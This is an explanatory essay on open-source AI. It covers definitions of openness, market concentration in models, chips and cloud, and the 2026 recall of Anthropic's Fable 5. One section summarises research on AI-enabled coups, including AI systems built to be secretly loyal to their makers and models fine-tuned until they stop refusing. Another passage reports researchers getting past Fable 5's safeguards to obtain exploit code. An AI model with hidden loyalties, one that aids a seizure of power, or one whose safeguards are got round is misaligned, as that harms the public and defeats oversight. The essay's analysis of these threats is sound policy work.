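# Open-source AI as a counter to concentrated power, and the limits of openness at the frontier

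## What is an open AI platform, and which of its parts can be opened?

An AI platform is an AI model together with the tools, data, hosting and hardware on which other people build. Its developer can keep all of this private and sell access to it, publish some of the parts, or publish nearly everything that can be shared as a file. People loosely call the more open end of this range "open-source AI", after open-source software, whose licences let anyone use, read, change and pass on the code. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 96% of the world's code bases contain such software. This wide use is one reason many people expect open AI to keep a few companies from controlling the technology. The comparison with software is limited, because the code that people write is a small part of what makes an AI system work.

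### The parts, and what publishing each one allows

The developer of a language model, the kind of model behind a chatbot, gathers training data, mostly text, and runs code to clean it, filter it and split it into short pieces called tokens. The training code then gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next token with the actual one, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the correct token more probable. After very many of these steps, the weights hold what the model has learned about language, facts and reasoning. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights, in a file that can be several hundred gigabytes, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*.

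This long first round of training produces a base model. The developer then fine-tunes it, training it further on a much smaller collection, such as sample answers or people's judgements of which of two replies is better, until it behaves like a useful assistant. Running the finished model to get answers is called inference, and every answer uses computing power. Most people use a model through a hosted service. The provider runs the model on its own or rented machines, and customers send requests through an app or through an API, an interface for other programs. The provider also adds filters for harmful content, search over documents, usage logs and software that connects the model to other programs. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) presents these parts as a stack, with chips and other infrastructure at the bottom, the model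 in the middle and the product on top. The paper came out of a meeting of more than forty researchers and practitioners that Mozilla and Columbia University held in February 2024.

Publishing the training data lets outsiders see which sources the model learned from, how they are slanted, and whose copyrighted work they include. It also lets outsiders remove material and retrain the model, which matters because, as Basdevant and colleagues note, there seems to be no easy way to remove information from a trained model without retraining it. The processing and training code let others repeat the procedure on the same data or on their own. Intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights the developer saves during training) let researchers follow how the model changed. With the evaluation code and test data, they can check the developer's claimed scores.

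The weights matter most for practical use. Anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model inside their own network, so private data never reaches an outside firm. They can also adapt the model. According to AI Central, a light form of fine-tuning takes hours on a single high-end graphics chip. And they can keep using the model whatever its developer later decides. When Anthropic retired two of its Claude models from its API, every application built on them had to move to another model or stop working. A firm with its own copy of a model does not face that problem. None of these uses requires the training data or the training code.

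The software around a model can be published like any other software, and others can then use it to build a rival service or run it with a different model. But even a free model needs chips to produce every answer, and chips cannot be downloaded. Basdevant and colleagues warn that adapting large models also takes substantial investment in chips, and that openness alone therefore does not undo the advantage of well-resourced laboratories.

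### Closed, open-weight and fully open

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and others can use the model only through a hosted service. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, whether or not the developer also publishes the data and code. A fully open model comes with its weights, its training code, and either its training data or enough information about the data to rebuild it.

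Most well-known downloadable models are only open-weight. IT-Online's *What is Open Weights?* (2026) reports that the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, holds that weights alone limit outsiders to superficial fine-tuning and leave them unable to replicate or properly audit the training. AI Central observes that most organisations running such models accept this because they want to use and adapt a model, not rebuild one. How much the limits matter can depend on the use. A hospital that has to account for a model's errors needs to know what went into it, while a shop that wants a customer-service assistant may not.

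### The definition of open-source AI, and the quarrel over data

The Open Source Initiative approved version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. A system qualifies if anyone may

- use it for any purpose without asking permission,
- study how it works and inspect its components,
- modify it for any purpose,
- share it, with or without modifications.

These four freedoms come from free software, where they depend on having the source code, the form in which programmers change a program. For machine learning, the definition gives this role to the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and what it calls data information, which means enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system".

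To provide data information, the developer must describe where all the data came from and how people selected, labelled and filtered it, including any data that cannot be shared. The developer must also list the public data and where to find it, as well as the data that third parties supply, even if they charge a fee. Clubic's *Open source ou open weights* points out that no clause requires the developer to publish the dataset itself.

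That omission caused the quarrel. *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, on Schneier on Security, argues that training data is what programs a neural network, so the data is the source code, and a definition that permits secret data permits secret source. Kühn (2024), writing for the Software Freedom Conservancy, objects in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”* that without the training sets, the public cannot reproduce how anyone built the system, and companies gain a respected label for models that do not deserve it. He is less sure what the right rule would be. He considers freely licensed public data the ideal, leaves room for some compromise, and guesses that a good answer will take at least a decade. He called for the text to be published as recommendations.

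The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* make the case for the rule. Engineers who want to change a trained model do not usually start from its data, and the volunteers who worked on the definition rated the training and processing code as more important. Much data also cannot be shared lawfully. Privacy law protects medical records, for instance, and a right to train on a text often does not include a right to republish it. Requiring the release of every dataset would, on this view, confine open-source AI to a tiny niche while closed competitors trained on everything. Users who distrust the unshareable data can leave it out and retrain on the rest.

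The argument from engineering practice would also justify leaving out the description of the data, because someone who only wants to adjust a trained model seldom needs more than the weights and some fine-tuning code. The reason to require a description is the freedom to study, and the data itself is plainly better for study. The legal argument is stronger, but it covers only data that the developer may not share and gives no reason to withhold the rest. The critics' rule also has a weakness, since few people have the computing power to rebuild a large model even with the whole dataset. Inspecting the data takes far less computing power, and the right to inspect may be more valuable than the right to rebuild.

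The Open Source Initiative has since taken a firmer position than its own definition on data that a developer could lawfully publish. Its answers to questions state that such data "must be shared". Its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) also lists the complete training data among the requirements, and allows detailed information instead where the data cannot be distributed. Kühn had reported that the organisation refused a stricter rule because no existing system could meet it. That reason has weakened. The 2025 report cites OLMo, a project of the American research institute Ai2, as an example of models trained entirely on open datasets, so a strict category would be small but not empty.

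People still disagree about what "open source" means for AI. Two early critics, Amanda Brock of OpenUK and Bruce Perens, who wrote the original definition of open-source software, had not changed their minds when FOSS Force (2025) went back to them after almost a year. In June 2026 the Open Source Initiative (2026) announced a two-year fellowship whose tasks include building agreement on what the label means for AI.

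### Degrees of openness

The definition draws a single line, and most commercial models fall on the wrong side of it. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025) name Llama, Mixtral and Granite among the many that do not comply. For anyone who wants to compare the models below the line, a yes or no is of little help. White and colleagues therefore separate two properties that the word "open" runs together. Openness, in their usage, concerns the licence: either it allows free use, modification and redistribution or it does not. Completeness concerns how many of 17 components the developer releases. Their framework sorts releases into three classes, each of which includes everything in the class beneath it:

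- **Class III, Open Model:** the architecture, the final weights, a technical report, evaluation results, and short documents ("cards") that describe the model and its data. Others can use the model, build on it and sell what they build, but they cannot reproduce it or confirm every claim about it.
- **Class II, Open Tooling:** also the code for training, inference and evaluation, the test data, and supporting libraries. Others can check the developer's results and debug the model.
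- **Class I, Open Science:** also a full research paper, the training datasets, the processing code and the intermediate checkpoints. Others can follow and repeat the whole process.

Under *The Model Openness Framework*, a release does not qualify for a class if any component required for that class has a restrictive licence, though the datasets in Class I may carry any licence or none. An open-weight model without its training code can reach Class III at best. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends the framework as the common vocabulary for judging publicly beneficial AI, and notes that the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, already uses it as its reference.

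Governments have since adopted their own labels. In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) approved a non-binding text that treats openness as a spectrum with four labelled points. "Weights Available AI" comes with weights and the code to run them, under a licence that restricts use. "Open Weights AI" comes with the same files under an open-source licence. "Open Source AI" adds the training code and the training data, except where sharing the data is legally or technically impossible, in which case a description replaces it. "Open Source AI with Open Data" allows no such exception. The Open Source Initiative, which helped to draft the text, acknowledges that the exception is narrower than the one in its own definition. The ministers therefore moved some way towards the initiative's critics on this disputed point. The everyday term "open-weight model" covers both of the G7's lower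 labels, which differ only in their licences.

### Licences that restrict use, and openwashing

Meta's Llama models, first released in 2023, are the standard example of models released under a restrictive licence, although Meta has called them open source. According to TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, the licence restricts commercial use above certain numbers of users, forbids using Llama to train competing models, and sets limits by place and by purpose. The terms have varied between versions, and some later versions excluded people in the European Union. Such conditions violate the first of the four freedoms, which is to use the system for any purpose without asking permission. White and colleagues do not count the Llama 2 licence as open source for this reason.

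A licence with these restrictions can let a model spread widely and still give its owner a veto over its use by serious rivals. A small firm or a university may never notice the restrictions. But a cap on the number of users binds a company just when it has grown large enough to challenge Meta, and a ban on training competing models binds the people most likely to offer an alternative.

It is unclear how well such terms would hold up in court. Software licences rest on copyright, and a file of weights may contain nothing that copyright protects. Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation told TechTarget that weights are basically data. That doubt weakens restrictions, but it also leaves users of permissive licences unsure what they have received. To deal with the problem, the foundation released OpenMDW 1.1, a licence framework made for models, in May 2026. In practice, about 65% of the models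 on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing them, carried no licence at all, according to a count that White and colleagues cite. They also describe developers who fine-tune a restricted model and release the result under a permissive licence, which the original terms do not allow.

"Openwashing", modelled on "greenwashing", means presenting something as more open than it is. A developer can do it by calling a model open source while restricting its use, as critics accuse Meta of doing. A developer can also do it by releasing weights under a fully free licence and calling them open source without providing the code and data used to produce them. The remedy in the G7 text is for anyone who describes an AI as open to state which components are available and under what restrictions.

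The table applies that advice to four systems. OLMo is fully open, GLM-5 is a 744-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, gpt-oss is OpenAI's open-weight release, and Claude is Anthropic's closed model family. The entries follow AI Central, except for OLMo's terms. For those, the source is a trial in which volunteers applied the Open Source Initiative's definition to existing models. OLMo passed, but the trial did not certify it. Each licence covers a particular release, so later versions may come on different terms.

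| Part | OLMo | GLM-5 | gpt-oss | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Published | Published | Published | Withheld |
| Terms for the weights | Compatible with the four freedoms | MIT (permissive) | Apache 2.0 (permissive) | None offered |
| Training code | Published | Not published in full | Not published in full | Withheld |
| Training data | Published | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
| Who can run it | Anyone with the hardware | Anyone with the hardware | Anyone with the hardware | Customers, through a hosted service |
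| Chips for inference | User buys or rents them | User buys or rents them | User buys or rents them | Come with the service |

Users have far more practical freedom with the other three models than with Claude. OLMo differs from the two open-weight models in how much people can learn about how it was made. In the last row, publishing a model changes who has to find the chips but does not supply them.

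### Measuring concentration

Whether openness loosens the hold of a few firms is partly a question about market shares. The simplest measure is the combined share of the largest firms, say the top two or the top four. It ignores how the shares divide within that group, so economists also use the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares of all the firms:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here each s is a firm's market share, written as a fraction. A monopoly gives H = 1. With n firms of equal size, H = 1/n, so 1/H is the number of firms. When firms differ in size, 1/H is the "effective number" of suppliers, meaning the number of equal firms that would produce the same concentration. Competition authorities often write the shares as percentages, which makes H 10,000 for a monopoly.

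An invented example shows why the choice of market matters. Suppose that three developers' models account for 60%, 30% and 10% of all AI use, and that each developer hosts its own model. Then H = 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46, and the effective number of suppliers is about 2.2. If the leader publishes its weights and five independent firms take over the hosting of its model in equal parts, each has 12% of the market. Among hosts, H falls to 5 × 0.0144 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.172, the effective number rises to about 5.8, and the share of the two largest drops from 90% to 42%. Among developers of base models, the effective number is still 2.2. If all seven hosts rent their machines in equal parts from two cloud companies, the effective number of cloud suppliers is 2.

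So a claim about whether openness has reduced concentration means little unless it specifies the layer. The index H also doesn't account for whether customers could readily leave with a copy of the model, which would reduce the power that a firm with a large share has over them.

Advocates of openness claim that more open platforms make power less concentrated. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* promises more models, more competition and an escape from "AI monoculture", because more people get access to the technology. Download counts cannot establish this effect on power, which requires either that market shares shift at a layer where a large share gives a firm power over others, or that customers gain a real ability to leave. Sceptics claim that not every platform can be fully open, because of what training costs, what the law forbids, or what malicious people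 could do with the most capable systems. If both claims are right, how much good openness can do depends on how far the best open models trail the best closed ones, and on how much of a company's power comes from being ahead.

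## How could more open platforms spread power?

People who argue for open AI usually fear that a few companies, or a government that can give those companies orders, will decide who may use the technology and for what. They want many others to be able to hold, run and change the models. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, set out an early theory of openness in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He separately considered openness in source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, and expected the short-term effects to be mostly good. According to a 2024 essay published by Chatham House, the London policy institute, he also saw the risk of centralised control.

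Bostrom was much less sure about the long term. He argued that letting competitors read the leader's code shrinks the leader's advantage, but that developers in a close race may feel unable to slow down for safety. The Chatham House authors worry less about this risk and want governments to treat the decentralisation of AI power as a goal in itself, comparable to antitrust policy.

On 24 July 2026, twenty-five companies and organisations signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter aimed at American policymakers and hosted by Nvidia. The signatories argue that open weights widen access to AI, increase competition, give customers control and avoid dependence on a few closed models. They ask the government to expand access to computing power for startups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and tools, and avoid premature restrictions on open models. They also defend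 distillation, training one model on another's outputs, as an ordinary technique.

The first signatories included

- the technology companies Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell and Palantir,
- the model developers Mistral, Black Forest Labs, Arcee AI and Reflection,
- the model-sharing site Hugging Face,
- the non-profits Mozilla and the Linux Foundation,
- the investors Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator and Emergence Capital.

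OpenAI, Google and SpaceX joined the following weekend, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) counted 235 signatories by 2 August and reported that Microsoft had led the effort. A day later, Microsoft's page for *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) showed more than 270. Anthropic did not sign and published its own position.

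Many of these companies would make money from the policy they recommend. *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI*, a Hindustan Times editorial, favours open weights but acknowledges this. Nvidia has a wider market for its chips if many small builders need them than if only a handful of laboratories do. Meta, which has since changed course, could undercut its closed rivals with free Llama models because it earned its money from advertising. OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling its models against its terms, then signed a letter that defends distillation.

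Economists call two products complements if people use them together, so that a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other. Chips, cloud computing and business software are all complements of AI models, so companies that sell them gain when models are cheap. This doesn't make the letter's arguments wrong, but it is a reason for some caution about the claim that open weights will also create rivalry in chips and cloud services, since nothing the signatories ask for would obviously help a competitor of Nvidia.

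### Entry without the cost of training

A newcomer who can download a model does not have to train one. The Chatham House paper concedes that making a new model is prohibitively expensive, but sees more promise in adapting existing models, which often costs far less and gives smaller companies something to sell.

Suppose a company earns $1 on every million tokens it sells, after paying for inference. It would need to sell 500 trillion tokens to recover $500 million spent on training its own model, but only 1 trillion to recover $1 million spent on adapting somebody else's. If the company makes a tool for translating court records, and all the customers for such tools together buy 5 trillion tokens a year, then even with every one of those customers it would need a hundred years to recover the cost of training its own model, compared with about ten weeks for the adapted one.

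So the argument works best in markets too small to support a model of their own. But entry is equally cheap for everyone else. If ten companies adapt the same model and competition pushes the margin down to 10 cents, each needs to sell 10 trillion tokens to break even, which is two years of the whole market in the example. Some would fail, but customers would still be better off, and no single company would have much power over them. A developer that paid for the original training and earned the same margin would need to sell 5,000 trillion tokens, so cheap entry depends on somebody having another reason to pay for that training.

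It is also unclear how many people can make use of open models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out in an overview of the debate that many would-be entrants lack good data for fine-tuning, or the computing power to use and test a model at scale. A company that adapts an open model enters the market for products, but it does not develop base models itself and has to wait for somebody else to publish the next one.

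### Many sellers of the same model

The developer of a closed model decides who may sell access to it. Once a developer publishes the weights under a licence that allows commercial hosting, any company with suitable machines can offer the same model. The hosts sell nearly identical answers, so they have to compete on price, speed, reliability and how they treat customers' data. If one charges far above its costs, another can undercut it. Nvidia and its co-signatories expect this competition to lower costs and spread the benefits of AI.

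Cheap open models also limit what a closed developer can charge, even to customers who never use one. A customer will put up with a closed model's price only as long as

price of closed model ≤ price of open model + extra value of the closed model's answers + cost of switching.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that an open model costs $1 per million tokens, the closed model's better answers are worth $3 more to the customer, and the work of switching to the open model costs 50 cents per million tokens. The closed developer can then charge up to $4.50. If the open model improves until the closed model's answers are worth only 50 cents more, the limit falls to $2.

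The limit does not help a customer whose task the open model cannot do. The signatories seem to accept this, since they expect organisations to use cheap specialised models for most work and keep frontier models for "genuine frontier problems". That would leave the developers of the best closed models with much pricing power over the problems where people need them most.

### The power to leave

A customer of a closed model can lose access to it overnight. For example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, and on the same day gave a small number of cybersecurity partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later, it switched both off for every customer worldwide.

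The order that led to this came from the US Commerce Department. Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, report that the department used its export control powers to send Anthropic a private letter requiring it to get permission before any foreign national, anywhere, used either model. This covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it could comply only by cutting off everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

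The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic thought this a poor reason for a recall, and complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the conclusion, later reported that several weaker models could find the same weaknesses, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot.

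The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again, as Bove (2026) recounts in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and the public got Fable 5 back on 1 July, after 19 days without it. By then Anthropic had promised the government early access to future models and had trained a new filter against the Amazon technique. The filter also blocked more harmless requests.

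The order would not have affected people who had built on published weights. According to The Next Web, China's Zhipu AI launched its GLM-5.2 model the next day and cited the order as evidence that nobody could rely on American models. Its shares rose 33%. The Hindustan Times editorial makes the same case for countries outside the United States, arguing that without open weights, a single foreign government can switch off a national capability.

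The episode is better evidence of government power than of company power. Anthropic wanted to keep selling the model, but because it controlled all access, the government could control access with one letter. The effect also spread beyond Anthropic. Ghaffary and Eastland report that, at the government's request, OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 Sol model only to partners the administration had approved. No such letter could recall a model that thousands of people had already copied, which limits the government's power but also means that a dangerous model could not be withdrawn.

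Having the weights does not make a customer entirely safe. A government can forbid people to use a model they already hold, and a cloud company can shut off the machines they run it on. A downloaded copy also does not improve on its own, so its owner still depends on some developer for a better one. And Anthropic's customers did not lose everything in June, since the company's older models stayed available throughout.

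Krikorian (2026), the chief technology officer of Mozilla, argues in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* that the software around a model may be harder to leave than the model itself. This software controls what an application can access, remember and do, and a customer whose records and routines are in one company's software will find it costly to move, no matter how many models are free. He compares such customers to farmers who bought their tractors outright while the manufacturer kept control of the software. He advises developers to keep their accumulated data in portable formats and to have an open model ready for use even while they mainly pay for a closed one. This lowers the cost of switching in the inequality above, so it also helps customers who stay with the closed model.

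### Languages, values and uses

Yann LeCun made the best-known version of the cultural argument when he was Meta's chief AI scientist. In a statement that CSET quotes, he warned that proprietary systems "will soon mediate everyone’s digital diet", which he considered a greater short-term danger than any imagined catastrophe from the misuse of open ones. He said open platforms have overwhelming benefits for progress, safety, economic development and cultural diversity. The argument is that if people get most of their information through AI assistants, whoever trains the assistants influences what people read, which opinions seem normal and which languages the assistants handle well.

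A large company has little commercial reason to serve a language with few speakers, but open tools let the speakers do the work themselves. The Chatham House essay gives several examples. More than 1,000 researchers built BLOOM, a fully open model from 2022 that works in 46 languages. Polyglot-Ko was the best model for Korean when the essay was written. Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation, used open-source technology to build its own AI systems and protect its language and tribal knowledge from outside companies. Openness gave Te Hiku Media power even though it did not want everything to be open, because it could use tools available to anyone and still control what it made with them.

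A group that adapts a base model can teach it a dialect or a different tone with a modest amount of data, but it can't easily find, let alone correct, every political or moral slant the model took from its original training. Some of these slants show up only in certain languages. *PowerBench* (2026), a test of how far language models help users who want to shift power, cites a study of eight models by Piedrahita and colleagues (2026). The models favoured democratic values and leaders, but became more favourable to authoritarian figures when users wrote in Mandarin, and this held even for models from American developers. A hundred local versions of one model could therefore differ in all the ways their makers intended and still share slants that their makers never noticed.

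### Outside scrutiny and common failures

If only the developer can examine a model, the developer also decides what the public learns about its faults. Publishing the weights reduces this power. Outsiders can then run as many tests as they can afford, without asking permission or going through a hosted service's filters. They can also inspect the model's internal calculations and be sure that nobody has changed the model between tests. Nvidia and its co-signatories argue on this basis that open models may be safer, since closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect".

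That is a fair point about the original release, but it is less convincing about the versions people use. According to CSET, developers of adapted models often test them less rigorously than the original developer tested the base model, and some do not disclose what they changed. An adapted model that runs privately inside a company is no easier for outsiders to examine than a closed one.

The signatories also argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. If a country's hospitals, banks and offices all depend on two or three such models, one security breach, outage or bad update can stop a large part of the economy at once. With a published model, organisations can run separate copies on separate machines, so an outage at one host leaves the others working. This protects well against service failures but does nothing against a flaw in the weights, because every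 copy has the same flaw.

### Ten platforms on three base models

The number of platforms can overstate how far openness has spread power, because several platforms may depend on the same base model. Suppose, in another invented example, that ten platforms have equal shares of a market. The Herfindahl index is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, and the effective number of suppliers is 10. If seven of the platforms adapt base model A, two build on B, and one builds on C, then the index counted by base model is 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54, and the effective number is about 1.9.

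Which of the two numbers matters depends on the kind of power at issue. The figure of 10 is the better guide to prices, since ten sellers compete for the same customers. It is also the better guide to the risk of being cut off, because the developer of A cannot take back the weights that seven platforms already hold. But the market has fewer than two suppliers when it comes to deciding how models are built and released. The developer of A still decides whether to publish a successor and under what licence, and it made the choices about data and values that all seven platforms inherited.

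The same goes for hidden flaws. If each base model has an independent 5% chance of a serious flaw in a given year, then in the market above there is a 5% chance that A has one and at least seven platforms fail together. If each of the ten platforms had its own independent base model, the chance of seven or more failing in the same year would be less than one in ten million. The average number of failures is the same in both markets, half a platform per year, but separate base models protect against a failure that hits most people at once and leaves them with no other platform to turn to.

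Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same system, or on systems that share parts. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses a mathematical model to show that this can do harm even when no system fails. Companies in the model hire from one pool of applicants, and each ranks them with either a common algorithm or its own human evaluators. Even if the algorithm is more accurate than the humans and each company does better by choosing it, the companies together can end up with worse hires than if all had used their own evaluators. This is because companies that share a ranking also share its mistakes, while a second, independent ranking would add new information.

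When different decision systems repeat the same mistake, an applicant can be rejected everywhere because of one error. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) tested how often this happens. Sharing training data reliably made decision systems more likely to fail the same individuals. The results were mixed for systems built on the same base model, and depended a good deal on how the developers had adapted it. That is somewhat encouraging for open platforms, because different adaptations of one model need not all make the same mistakes.

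More recent work is less encouraging about separate base models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture agreed more often, but the larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different developers. The assumption of independence in the example above is thus too generous, and even ten separately trained base models would offer less variety than ten independent ones.

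Free base models could make the problem worse. If one of them is clearly the best, most people who build on open models will choose it. Krikorian, who firmly supports openness, warns that open models are already skewed towards particular regions and providers, and asks developers not to settle on whichever is cheapest at the moment. Fixing this would take more independent developers of base models, and adapting an existing model does not add one.

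### Insurance against a small group seizing control

Beyond power in markets and culture, some advocates warn of a more extreme danger, that a few people could use AI to take over a country. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), of the research organisation Forethought, state this concern most strongly in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They observe that, until now, nobody could seize or hold a state without the help of many others. Soldiers had to follow orders and officials had to keep working, and a coup could fail because enough of them refused. AI systems that can do their work would remove that obstacle.

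They describe three ways this could happen. A head of government could replace human personnel with AI systems that obey only him. The leaders of an AI company could build systems secretly loyal to them and wait for the army to adopt those systems. Or a few people inside a company or government could keep exclusive access to AI that far surpasses humans at designing weapons, planning, persuading and hacking, and use it to gain power until nobody can stop them.

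Open models would help most against a group trying to seize power with AI that only it can access. If opposition parties, courts, journalists and other governments have models almost as good as the group's, they can defend their networks, recognize propaganda and plan a response. This requires open models to be close behind the best closed ones, and the defenders to have enough chips to run them at scale. If AI were improving very quickly, a lag of a few months might be too long.

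Openness protects less against secret loyalties. Outsiders can search a published model for hidden behaviour, but this only helps if the army uses that same model. Even then, nobody can yet guarantee finding behaviour that a skilled developer has hidden well.

Open models may increase the danger from a ruler with obedient AI. Bove reports that earlier in 2026 the US Department of Defense declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. A government that runs a downloaded model on its own computers doesn't need a supplier's consent, and it can also fine-tune the model until it stops refusing requests.

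Davidson and his co-authors recommend that AI developers make and enforce rules against such misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and give several independent parties access to the most capable ones. They also recommend that governments buy the AI in critical systems from more than one provider. These measures would break up exclusive access without anyone publishing the weights.

One objection to going further, to full publication, is that wide access could also make it easier to overthrow a government. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises this concern in discussing Mythos, Anthropic's line of models with unusual hacking skills. It argues that once open models have such skills, a much smaller group could attack important digital infrastructure, and that a small group might not need overwhelming force if it causes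 disruption at the right moment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar, broader argument that neither concentrated nor wide access is automatically safe, and that the result depends on whether institutions can hold the people with power to account.

Open models are therefore a kind of insurance. They would help only if somebody tried to take over with AI that others lacked, and only if the open models were good enough at that moment. In the meantime, people can use the same models to do harm. Better open models would give more protection against a takeover but may also lead to more harm.

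## Which parts of the industry stay concentrated when models are open?

A company that downloads a model's weights still needs chips, machines, software and customers. If a few firms control those things, they keep much of their power no matter how many models are free. The best-known version of this argument is *Open (For Business)* (Widder, Whittaker and West, 2023), which *Nature* published in revised form in 2024. Whittaker is the president of the Signal Foundation, which runs the private messaging app Signal, and West is at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies.

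### What openness provides, and what it leaves out

Widder and colleagues asked which of the resources needed to build and run a large AI system can be made open. They also studied how technology companies adopted open-source software from the 1990s onwards, and who was using the word "open" in debates about regulation.

The paper credits open AI with three benefits. Outsiders can inspect the parts that a developer publishes (transparency), use them again if the licence allows it (reuse), and build on them, for instance by fine-tuning a model for a particular job (extension). The paper claims that even all three benefits together do not produce real competition or democratic control. It takes no position on whether openness is good in general.

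Widder and colleagues conclude that the fullest openness is necessary for a level playing field but not sufficient. The developer of a base model makes the most consequential decisions before release, and publishing the model does not give others the means to make those decisions themselves. Openness does nothing to lower the cost of running a large model for many people. Transparency is also less useful than in ordinary software, because a model's code and documentation don't reveal how it will perform in a given setting, whereas a programmer can often work out from a program's code what it will do. Even the non-commercial projects that publish everything usually rent their computing power from large technology companies.

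They started the paper after noticing that many of the loudest advocates for exempting open-source AI from European regulation were the large companies that open AI was supposed to threaten. They take this as a sign that those companies expected to gain. That seems a fair inference about a firm such as Meta, which made its money from other businesses, but it is weaker for the industry as a whole, because companies that sell chips and companies that sell access to closed models have different interests.

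The paper says that, with rare exceptions, only a few large technology corporations can create and deploy large AI systems from start to finish. That claim has held up poorly. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu AI, none of them a technology giant in 2023, have since trained strong models and published the weights. The rest of the paper's argument has to be checked separately for each layer of the industry.

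### Chips

Nvidia designs most of the chips that train and run AI models. Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter that ended on 26 July 2026, of which $89.0 billion came from data centres, more than twice as much as a year earlier. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) puts the company's share of the market for data-centre graphics chips at more than half, which is cautious, since many estimates from 2024 and 2025 were above 80%. A 50% share adds 0.25 to the Herfindahl index, which means the market has fewer than four effective suppliers, and an 80% share means it has fewer than 1.6.

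Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all rely on TSMC in Taiwan to make their most advanced AI chips. The market research firm TrendForce put TSMC's share of the world's contract chipmaking at about 70% in the second quarter of 2025, which makes the market about as concentrated as one with two equal-sized suppliers. That figure covers all kinds of chips, and TSMC's position is stronger in the most advanced ones.

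Published weights could in principle weaken Nvidia's hold on the chip market, because anyone can adapt an open model to a rival's chips without asking its developer. But the largest developers of closed models are also the customers most able to do without Nvidia. Fortune (2026) named OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Anthropic among those building their own chips. A small firm that runs an open model can't do that and will usually buy or rent what everyone else uses. Nvidia therefore doesn't have to win the contest between models; it "benefits simply if nobody else does", according to Jon Peddie Research, which follows the graphics chip industry.

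As a hypothetical example, suppose that the big closed developers get 60% of their chips from Nvidia and everyone who runs open models gets 90% from it. If closed models account for 70% of the demand for chips, Nvidia's share is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 69%. If closed models' share of demand falls to 30% as open models become more popular, Nvidia's share rises to 81%. In that case, wider use of open models would make the chip market more concentrated. The opposite could happen if the hosts of open models, who compete hard on price, moved to cheaper chips faster than the closed developers did. But Nvidia lists a "thriving open-model ecosystem" among its sources of growing demand.

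### Cloud computing and data centres

Three American companies rent out most of the world's cloud computing. According to Synergy Research Group, Amazon had 29% of the market in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%. The other 38% is split among many smaller companies, so the effective number of suppliers is about seven. By this measure, cloud computing is much less concentrated than chips. But these shares cover every kind of cloud service, and a customer who needs thousands of connected AI chips has fewer companies to choose from.

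The index also treats the suppliers as independent rivals, although they are not entirely independent. *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (Kirkwood, 2025) recounts that the British competition authority found an "interconnected web" of more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. The authority worried that companies controlling something every model developer needs could restrict access to protect themselves from competition.

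Publishing weights helps more with cloud computing than with chips, because a customer who can move a model to another cloud can more easily refuse a price rise. It may not change the large clouds' market shares, since many independent hosts rent their machines from them.

### Data and the people who prepare it

Reliable market shares for training data are hard to find, partly because developers collect much of it themselves and never sell it. Some of the raw material is free, such as Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages that has supplied text for many models. Developers then add more expensive data, such as licensed books and news, or answers that paid specialists write and grade.

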